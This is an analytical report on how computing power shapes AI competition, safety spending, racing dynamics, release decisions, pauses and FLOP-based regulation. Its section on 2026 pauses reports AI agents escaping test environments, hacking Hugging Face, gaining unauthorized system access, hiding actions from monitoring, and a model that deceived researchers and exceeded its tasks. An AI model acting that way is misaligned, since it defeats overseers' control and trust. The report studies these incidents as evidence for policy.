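Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies with relatively little compute, so how far open-weight models lag behind the best models is a rough measure of how well such companies keep up. For every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap in scores on the same day was 8 points.

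This definition is generous to open-weight models. Epoch AI reestimated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. If its central score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months. The 8-point gap suggests a similar lag, since the frontier takes about seven months to rise that much. The true lag may be longer than six months, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't release all of their best models.

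Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months and about 7 points for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. The lag has therefore grown only slightly, if at all, while the frontier has advanced a long way.

More recent measurements cover particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking, measured in October 2026, and about seven months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the lag in hacking at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for earlier models. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in AISI's tests, was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

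Some of the shorter figures measure the gap differently. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time between the date a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on another index and the open-weight model's release. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind, because it scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) adds that a single number doesn't show which capabilities the open models have matched.

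Many customers only need a model that matches the best ones in the capabilities they use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that almost nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

### Why a gap can shrink and widen at once

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a frontier developer that keeps increasing its investment in training with a developer whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. If they start with the same effective compute, C₀, then after t years they have

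fixed budget: C₀ × (g_h × g_a)^t

frontier: C₀ × (g_h × g_a × g_i)^t

where g_h is the yearly improvement in computing per dollar, g_a the yearly improvement in algorithms and data, and g_i the yearly growth in the frontier developer's investment.

Let P(C) be a measure of performance that changes smoothly with effective compute C and never falls as C rises. Fogelson and colleagues call it "meek" if, for any growth rates b > a > 1 and any starting point C₀,

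P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

and "mighty" if the gap doesn't vanish. A measure with a ceiling, such as a percentage score, is always meek, because both developers eventually approach the ceiling. A measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than ln(ln C). (The proof also assumes that its slope against ln(ln C) eventually only rises or only falls.) If performance grows with ln C, as capability on the ECI roughly does, the gap widens by the same amount every year. If it grows with ln(ln C), the gap settles at a constant.

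The paper illustrates this with METR's time horizon, which has no ceiling, and the success rate on tasks of a fixed length, which has one. It uses g_h = 1.36, g_a = 2.8 and g_i = 3, so effective compute grows 3.8-fold a year on the fixed budget and 11.4-fold at the frontier. The developer with the fixed budget then follows the same path at ln(3.8)/ln(11.4), or 55 percent, of the frontier's speed. With a horizon that doubles every seven months at the frontier, the paper's formulas give these results:

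| Years after an equal start | Ratio of investment | Time horizon, frontier and fixed budget | Success on a one-hour task, frontier and fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9x | 64 minutes and 22 minutes | 51% and 29% |
| 4 | 81x | 11 hours and 80 minutes | 89% and 56% |
| 8 | 6,561x | 1,325 hours and 18 hours | 99.8% and 92.4% |

The gap in time horizon keeps growing, but the gap on the one-hour task peaks at about 34 percentage points after about 3.5 years, when the frontier developer is investing about 50 times as much as its rival. It is down to about 32 points when the ratio reaches a hundred, and later falls to 7. A customer with many one-hour jobs would therefore notice the difference most at around a fiftyfold lead, while a customer who wants to hand over a project lasting months would see it grow every year. These figures are only an illustration, and time horizons have recently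 grown faster than in this example.

When only the ranking matters, as when a contract goes to whoever has the best model, the frontier developer can keep winning even with a tiny advantage. The theoretical model also assumes that improvements in algorithms reach everyone. If leaders keep theirs secret, a fixed-budget developer takes longer to catch up, but on a meek measure it still catches up as long as some progress is shared.

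The frontier developer can triple its investment every year only if its revenue grows fast enough to justify the spending. Suppose revenue stopped supporting increases after four years, when the frontier developer was investing 81 times as much as the fixed-budget developer. The fixed-budget developer would then reach each frontier level about 3.3 years late, because shared progress takes that long to multiply effective compute by 81. The lag would stop growing, and it would shrink if the frontier developer had to cut its spending. The frontier developer could have to do so if customers mostly pay for tasks on which cheaper models catch up, since those tasks would bring it less and less extra revenue.

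### Renting chips to rivals

A developer with spare chips can also rent them to its rivals. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, began renting chips to Anthropic in May. The price in its prospectus was $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. Google then agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips from October. Together, the two contracts would bring in $26 billion a year. SpaceX's projected data center revenue is more than it earned in 2025 from its Starlink internet service, rocket launches and AI combined, according to Morales (2026) in *Google signs $920M monthly compute deal with SpaceX*.

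For a company in SpaceX's position, renting out a chip makes sense if

rent > value of using the chip itself + loss from strengthening a rival

SpaceX seems to have given up little by renting out the chips instead of using them for its own model, Grok. Fortune (2026) cites an analyst's estimate that Grok brings in less than $1 billion a year, which is less than Anthropic's rent for a single month. How much SpaceX lost by strengthening a rival is harder to judge. The deal helped Anthropic with its greatest weakness, a severe shortage of compute, but Grok had few customers to lose.

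SpaceX's prospectus describes the arrangement as making money from unused computing capacity. That fits a New York Times report, cited in IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*, that Colossus ran at less than half its capacity in 2025. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of delays and mismatched chips when SpaceX tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that SpaceX kept Colossus 2 for its own models at first, but the contract in the prospectus covers chips at both sites.

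The deals also came shortly before SpaceX sold shares to the public, when new revenue was especially useful. In *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, Alderson (2026) thinks the share sale, a real shortage of compute and an advantage in building data centers probably all played a part.

Internal messages suggest that SpaceX's leaders later doubted its models. In August, Musk briefly renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete" and told staff that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores. In November, the head of the AI division said the division was falling behind Anthropic. IBTimes UK attributes all of this to the New York Times. Because these messages came months after the first deal, they are weak evidence about why SpaceX made it.

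Renting out compute has since become a large part of SpaceX's business. In the third quarter, its AI division brought in $7.56 billion of the company's $14.58 billion in revenue. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5 percent of the company's revenue, or about $5 billion, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, puts the rentals at more than half of SpaceX's revenue, which seems too high because the AI division's revenue also includes Grok and the coding tool Cursor.

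SpaceX hasn't given up on training. Its AI division invested $16.44 billion in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue, and the company plans to spend over $74 billion on two new computing campuses. Rental income could help pay for a later attempt to catch up. But SpaceX acknowledges in its prospectus that it has to balance training Grok-5 against its customers' needs, and Musk said in November that Anthropic wanted far more capacity, possibly another 10 gigawatts. Rentals like these move chips toward the developers that earn the most from them, so even if every developer got a hundredfold increase in compute, much of the increase could end up with the leaders.

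### Does compute decide who leads?

Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Fortune that whoever controls the data center controls the application of AI. Epoch AI claims more narrowly that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. The rankings in the spring of 2026 were consistent with both claims. The second column below shows Epoch AI's median estimates, and the scores are from its data for May.

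| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | A leading model by May 2026 | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Muse Spark | 155.1 |

The match may be partly luck, since the scores are uncertain by several points and some of the compute estimates overlap. It also ended in June, when Anthropic's Fable 5 took the lead with a score of 162.5. Anthropic had begun using Colossus 1 only weeks earlier, mainly to serve customers, so the new chips probably contributed little to that model.

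Anthropic also caught up in revenue. OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, while OpenAI's annualized revenue was near $50 billion, according to PYMNTS. Axios reported in September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's figure was close to $70 billion, which would put the two companies about level. Either way, Anthropic caught up after starting the year with roughly two thirds of OpenAI's compute. It then used its revenue to help buy more, so additional compute can be a result of leadership as well as a cause.

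SpaceXAI used a great deal of compute on Grok 4 without taking the lead. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over seven times as much as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 150.0 to Grok 4's 147.4. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 about half a year after Grok 4, with roughly an 86th of the compute. At the rates estimated earlier, half a year of algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed by only a factor of two to three. Distillation might explain some of the remaining gap, but SpaceXAI probably also used its compute inefficiently. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, so the true ratios could be quite different.

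In none of these examples did a developer take the overall lead with a tenth of its rivals' total compute. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4, but by then GPT-5.2 was more than 5 points ahead. Anthropic overtook a company with about one and a half times its compute, and better methods and products can outweigh a difference that small. A hundredfold advantage would be much harder to overcome, unless the company that had it used it as poorly as SpaceXAI seems to have used Grok 4's compute.

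## Safety work, release decisions and pauses

More compute can make a developer more or less careful. Developers can use it for safety research and testing, but it also brings dangerous capabilities sooner and can change which company is ahead. These effects occur together in practice, so it is hard to tell what compute does by itself. An economic model can separate them, but its results depend on assumed values that nobody has measured.

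### Racing with a shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that divide their compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over this period at the pace

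dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

where K is total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is with the help of a model of capability F. Because of the square root, fourfold research compute doubles the pace at a given capability, and a hundredfold increase makes it ten times as fast. (The research production function used earlier gives the same tenfold gain with equal weights and an elasticity of 1.)

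The risk is that humans lose control of AI. Part of this risk builds up every month that a model of a given capability exists, and part comes with each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies both parts of the risk by e^(−S). A slower developer therefore spends longer at each capability level but reaches it with more safety knowledge.

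The three developers also compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three, but each considers only its own loss. The starting point, an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan doesn't present it as an estimate.

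| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of this, the losses of the other two developers for 0.5, and the prize for 7.5. Under a common rule for all three developers, the threshold falls to 0.25 points, because nobody's odds of winning change if everyone slows down equally.

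One developer slowing down alone achieves much less. If it cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If every developer has to put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5, they take the compute from customers and race harder, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Gan therefore doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will slow anyone down. Six companies signed this voluntary agreement in September 2026, and it covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

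Some of these results follow from how Gan set up the model. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half of their compute into research, so we should expect the prize to explain most of the racing. The prize's share of the extra risk also depends on the order of the calculation. Its share is 91 percent if the prize comes first in the calculation, and 39 percent if the developers first take full account of the danger they create. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, these shares fall to 69 and 20 percent.

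Under the common rule, the research share is 0.06 percent, so developers effectively stop improving their AI systems. They lose little by stopping in this model because their payoffs don't include revenue from customers and their compute doubles every six months whatever they do. A real developer that stopped improving its systems would probably struggle to pay for that growth in compute.

### A hundredfold jump in the model

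If every developer's compute jumps a hundredfold at the start of the takeoff period and the shares stay the same, Gan's equations give a period of 2.9 months instead of 18. This reduction is about sixfold, less than the tenfold gain in pace, because developers without the jump also get more compute over the 18 months.

Safety knowledge doesn't keep up because, in the model, it depends on time and on the share of compute that goes to safety, not on the amount. A developer that devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety therefore learns no more per month with a hundred times as many chips. With Gan's settings, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 93 percent, even though the developers spend far fewer months exposed to danger.

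Gan's model assumes that safety learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount, which Gan lists among the paper's limitations. Half of safety learning in the model needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. A hundredfold increase in total compute therefore does not speed up safety learning if the share stays the same. If the second half grew with the square root of the amount instead, the same increase would make safety learning 5.5 times as fast.

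| | Original compute | 100x, only the share matters | 100x, the amount matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period | 18 months | 2.9 months | 2.9 months |
| Safety knowledge at the end (S) | 1.55 | 0.25 | 1.38 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | about 93% | about 64% |

In the last column, the extra compute makes the race safer. Whether more compute makes the race safer or more dangerous therefore depends on whether safety research can make good use of it. Some safety research can, such as automated attacks on a developer's own systems. Deciding what would count as good evidence that a model is safe probably depends more on people and time.

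With more compute, slowing down also causes less delay. Halving the research share lengthens the takeoff by about four months at the original level of compute, but by only one month after the hundredfold increase. If only one developer got the extra compute, it would finish 15 months before its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would rise from a third to about 61 percent. It could spend a year of that lead on safety and still finish first.

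Gan's tests suggest that a faster race can leave developers less willing to slow down, even when the delay would be short. When Gan shortened the takeoff period to 9 or 12 months and kept the reward for a head start the same, the developers put 95 percent of their compute into capability research, compared with 33 percent for a 36-month period. The tests don't describe a jump in compute exactly, because Gan also adjusted the danger to keep the risk at full speed at 75 percent.

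### How much compute goes to safety

The model's 5 percent safety share is an assumption, and the developers don't publish real figures. The best-known pledge came in July 2023, when OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI far more capable than people. The Superalignment team, which was in charge of this work, lasted less than a year. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never provided the 20 percent and that its leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarizes a later New Yorker investigation, which put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent. OpenAI has since said the pledge was to safety work in general, not to that team.

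The pledge was also vague. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20 percent a year for four years or 5 percent a year. The pledge covered only compute secured by mid-2023, so its share of the total was bound to shrink as OpenAI added more. A fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 was 1.2 percent of what it had two years later, though the promised amount would be larger if "secured" included chips on order. After a hundredfold increase, 20 percent of the original compute is 0.2 percent of the new total.

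Monitoring is a newer kind of safety work, and the compute it needs grows automatically with a developer's total compute. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has used automated systems to monitor its most capable models during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. If a developer spent a quarter of its compute on such inference, monitoring would take another 5 percent of its total compute, as much as all safety research in Gan's scenario. But monitoring mostly catches bad behavior in current models, and may teach researchers little about how to make the next ones safe.

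OpenAI also told reporters in August that it was putting more compute into understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI didn't say how much.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares two ways to get more compute for safety, taking it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from research delays both better models and the point when research no longer needs its chips and customers can use them. In the baseline, taking it from customers sacrifices less. Giving up services worth about two months of the takeoff period, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a milder scenario.

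The answer reverses once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, because cutting such a large research budget then causes little delay. Gan thinks Anthropic is past this point, since its 2026 accounts show at least 73 percent of compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. But counting free users as customers could lower that share to about 66 percent, which still includes safety research, so Anthropic's capability research may be above or below the 64 percent threshold.

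### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called a "step change" in capabilities, and gave access only to selected partners. It said the model posed a high cybersecurity risk and that it wanted security professionals to strengthen their defenses first.

According to Mint, OpenAI's memo to investors that month cited the analyst Ben Thompson's view that a shortage of compute may also have influenced the decision. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so it had a reason to say this. But Richard Whaling, a researcher at a cybersecurity startup, made a similar point to Fortune (2026). He shared Anthropic's concern about misuse, but thought the company probably also lacked the chips to serve such a large model at scale.

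Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, in June. Its head of product management for research, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to" more confidence in its safeguards. Anthropic had also started renting Colossus 1 by then, so the added compute could explain the timing too.

Anthropic's internal records could help distinguish a chip shortage from concern about hacking as the reason for not releasing the model widely in April. They would show how many chips a wide release would have needed, how many were free, and whether the safeguards were ready before the new capacity was. Anthropic's choice of partners is also evidence. A company short only of chips could have raised the price and sold access to anyone willing to pay, while a company worried about hacking would have turned away some paying customers even if it had spare chips. The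 worried company would also have kept restricting the model without safeguards after more chips arrived.

Choosing security professionals as the first users fits Anthropic's account better. But if Anthropic couldn't have served the model widely anyway, it gave up little by restricting access. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a developer will hold back a model when it has enough chips to serve it widely.

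### Pauses with the chips in hand

The pauses later in 2026 are stronger evidence, because the companies had the capacity for the work they stopped. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It restarted the large run on August 28. Other research and work on customer products continued throughout, according to Fortune (2026).

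OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The standards require stronger isolation for programs that models write, and an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test gave them internet access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August. OODA Loop reports that some environments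 stayed closed until staff could review them or update the monitoring tools.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days and had teams of agents attack its defenses. The agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and resumed on October 1 with internet access barred. Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a separate review. One weakness could have let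 agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the two companies as competing fiercely for business customers. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the new model "critical"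 for cybersecurity risk, and that it is the company's first public model rated "high" for the ability to speed up AI development.

By a rough calculation, these decisions caused real losses, but small ones for companies of this size. At OpenAI's 2025 rate of spending, 11 days of research compute cost about $270 million. Its budget has grown since then, but some of the chips could be used for other work. At the frontier's recent pace, two weeks of lost progress is about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Gan's model, a two-week head start improves a rival's odds by only 3 or 4 percent. Having more compute probably kept the losses small, since OpenAI could continue other projects and had a replacement for GPT-6.1 ready within seven weeks.

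The pauses followed incidents and dangerous test results, so growing capability explains them better than growing compute does. None of them shows whether a developer would stop for a year. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's August pause and argued that developers should not set a fixed delay but give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that market pressure may not allow them that time.

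### Anthropic's changed promise

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its written commitment to pause. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing dangerous models, it had promised to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the rewritten policy, it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The old version had always allowed for changes, and Anthropic had warned in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

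The change is consistent with Gan's result on slowing down alone, since a company without a lead would give up its position for a modest reduction in risk. It also makes the promise depend on relative compute. If every developer's compute grows a hundredfold, none gains a lead and the condition for pausing may never hold, whereas Anthropic would have much less justification for not pausing if only its own compute grew that much.

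Six months later, Anthropic paused training in selected environments despite its weaker promise. The old promise had covered development as a whole. Anthropic now says that safety has to mature faster than capabilities, and it supports a coordinated and verifiable slowdown of the whole industry.

### Legal thresholds in FLOP

Some laws use the size of a training run to decide which developers have extra duties. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, from 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later reinforcement learning, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither law limits how large a run can be.

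GPT-4, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was above the European threshold. A run a hundred times larger would use about 200 times the compute of the European threshold and 20 times that of California's. A model trained with a hundredth of that run's compute would still exceed the European threshold. So as frontier models use more compute, a fixed threshold covers more models that are far behind the frontier.

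Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. If they reduce the compute needed for a given capability 3.5-fold a year, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train will take 10²⁵ FLOP in less than two years. At sixfold a year, that drop takes about 15 months. A model can then have the abilities that worried lawmakers and still fall below the compute threshold.

The shift away from ever larger training runs may already have had this effect. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with less than about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold, though OpenAI could still be covered because of its larger models. Neither threshold includes the compute used to run a finished model, so a company could give its agents a hundred times as much without crossing either one.

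The European Commission can change the threshold, and can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds. Raising the threshold as frontier training compute grows would keep the rules focused on a few large developers. But it would also exempt models as capable as the ones that first prompted the rules, just as many more companies became able to train them.

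## Why forecasts of these effects are uncertain

Forecasting what a hundredfold increase in compute will do for a developer requires estimating how much capability the compute will produce, how well that capability will translate into useful products, and how much revenue those products will earn, which then pays for more compute. Each estimate is uncertain, and the combined forecast is much less certain than any one of them.

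### How errors combine

Suppose a forecaster's best guess is that a hundredfold increase in compute will raise a developer's revenue twentyfold. The guess comes from multiplying three conversion factors, and the forecaster is 90 percent sure that each is within 3x of its best estimate in either direction. Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined width is the square root of the sum of the squares:

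width = √(ln(3)² + ln(3)² + ln(3)²) = √3 × ln(3) ≈ 1.90

The product is uncertain by a factor of about 6.7 either way (e^1.90, or equivalently 3^√3), so the 90 percent range for revenue runs from 3-fold to 134-fold. This factor is smaller than 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 because three independent errors are rarely all large in the same direction.

But the errors probably aren't independent. If algorithms improve faster than the forecaster expects, models will be more capable, cheaper to run and easier to sell, so the estimates of all three factors will be too low at once. In the table, a correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means they always move together.

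| Correlation between the errors | Combined uncertainty, either way | Range around a twentyfold guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7x | 3x to 134x |
| 0.5 | 14.7x | 1.4x to 295x |
| 1 | 27x | 0.7x to 540x |

Feedback can widen the range further. If the extra revenue buys a proportional amount of compute, the chain runs a second time. If the second round adds three new, independent errors, the uncertainty grows from 6.7x to 14.7x. If it instead repeats the first round's errors because the forecaster misjudged the same relationships, the uncertainty grows to 6.7 squared, or 45x. Rising chip prices would limit some of this growth, since each dollar of revenue would then buy less compute.

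Errors in growth rates compound over time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites studies suggesting that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, though any rate from two to six times remains possible. Over four years, efficiency would grow 16-fold at the lowest rate and about 1,300-fold at the highest.

### Compute never grew alone

More data would narrow these ranges only if it separated the effect of compute from the effects of everything else. To measure software progress as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it, forecasters need to know how capability depends on compute when the software stays the same. The history of frontier models doesn't show this, because compute and software changed together. Several explanations therefore fit that history equally well, which economists call an identification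 problem.

The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, while compute in the largest training runs has roughly quadrupled each year. If a hundredfold increase in compute raises the score by 16 points at the frontier, as in one of Meta's Llama families, compute accounts for about 5 of the 14 points and everything else for 9. If it raises the score by 30 points, as in the other family, compute accounts for about 9 and everything else for 5. The trend is consistent with both estimates, but they lead to different forecasts. If compute stopped growing and the other improvements continued, progress would slow to about 9 points a year in the first case and 5 in the second.

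Without more compute, other improvements would probably slow, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Staff and training data also grew over the same years as compute, which makes the effect of compute hard to isolate. Companies with better models also earn more and can buy more chips, so compute and capability would rise together to some extent even if compute contributed nothing.

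A developer could reduce some of this uncertainty by training models of several sizes with its 2023 methods and again with its 2026 methods. The results would show how much models improve with more compute under each set of methods, and whether the newer methods save more compute at larger sizes. The largest runs with old methods would be expensive and produce nothing worth selling, which is probably why no frontier developer has published such a test.

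Researchers could also look for changes in compute that were unrelated to the quality of a company's models, such as a data center that opened six months late because an electrical transformer hadn't arrived. They could compare that company's progress with its rivals' over the following months, though the evidence would be limited because there are so few frontier developers. To measure how capability affects revenue, a developer could give a random group of customers a better model at the same price and see how much more they spend. To measure how compute affects research, the developer could randomly vary how many chips its teams get, as Cunningham and colleagues propose.

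### A forecast of what happens if compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, get around the identification problem by assuming a particular link between compute and algorithms. They use it to forecast METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation is the growth economics equation that Tadepalli uses for research, but with experimental compute as the only input, so extra researchers or AI agents have no effect on the algorithms unless experimental compute also increases.

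If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of compute. OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. Under the model's assumptions, this means that

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent and algorithms stay the same. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

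Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite a value of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, a hundredfold increase in training compute makes the time horizon about 8 times as long if algorithms don't change. If experimental compute also grows a hundredfold and algorithms have time to respond, the assumed link between experimental compute and algorithmic progress raises that to about 59 times.

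The paper projects future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which the press reported in September 2025. In this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. AI systems would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent success in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the trend suggests. At 80 percent success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth has slowed.

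### If the assumption fails

The most important assumption is that only compute drives algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. On one set of estimates, halving the growth of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by 45 percent instead of 50. AI systems that do research could change the result much more. If they kept finding better algorithms with the same number of chips, the horizon could keep growing quickly after compute growth slowed, and the projected delays would shrink or disappear. The model's assumption excludes this possibility, and existing estimates of how well labour can replace compute are too inconsistent to show whether that is reasonable.

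Forecasters disagree about how likely such an acceleration is. Bengio's team reports a pilot study that asked how likely AI is to soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20 percent, while superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events in many fields, gave 8 percent.

The delays could also be longer than projected. The evidence for a constant γ comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. One slope fits both families well, but the gains seem to level off among the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues accounted for this leveling off, the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50 percent success grew from two years to seven.

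More recent measurements also fit the model poorly. It uses a time horizon that doubles about every seven months, but METR's newer figures put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. If the horizon's growth is proportional to that of compute, this speedup would require compute growth to rise from fourfold a year to about ninefold. OpenAI's electric power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and even with more efficient chips, its computing capacity grew only about 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025. Either something other than total compute sped up progress, as Epoch AI's account of reasoning models suggests, or the two sets of time horizons aren't quite comparable.

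### Limits of the time horizon

The time horizon is useful for long-range forecasts because it has no maximum, but it gets harder to measure as models improve. To know that a task takes a skilled person a month, testers have to pay skilled people to spend about a month on it. Having three people do each of twenty such tasks would take five years of work. Whitfill and colleagues had to infer many of their horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

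The figure also depends on the success rate that testers choose. The same model has a much longer horizon at 50 percent success than at 80 percent, and even 80 percent is too low for many jobs.

Bengio and colleagues add that the test tasks leave out much of what makes real software work difficult, including limited resources, missing information and coordination with other people. A month-long horizon in the tests therefore doesn't mean a company can hand a model a month-long project. If developers train their models on tasks like those in the tests, the horizon could also grow faster than the models' usefulness.

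### A trillion times the compute

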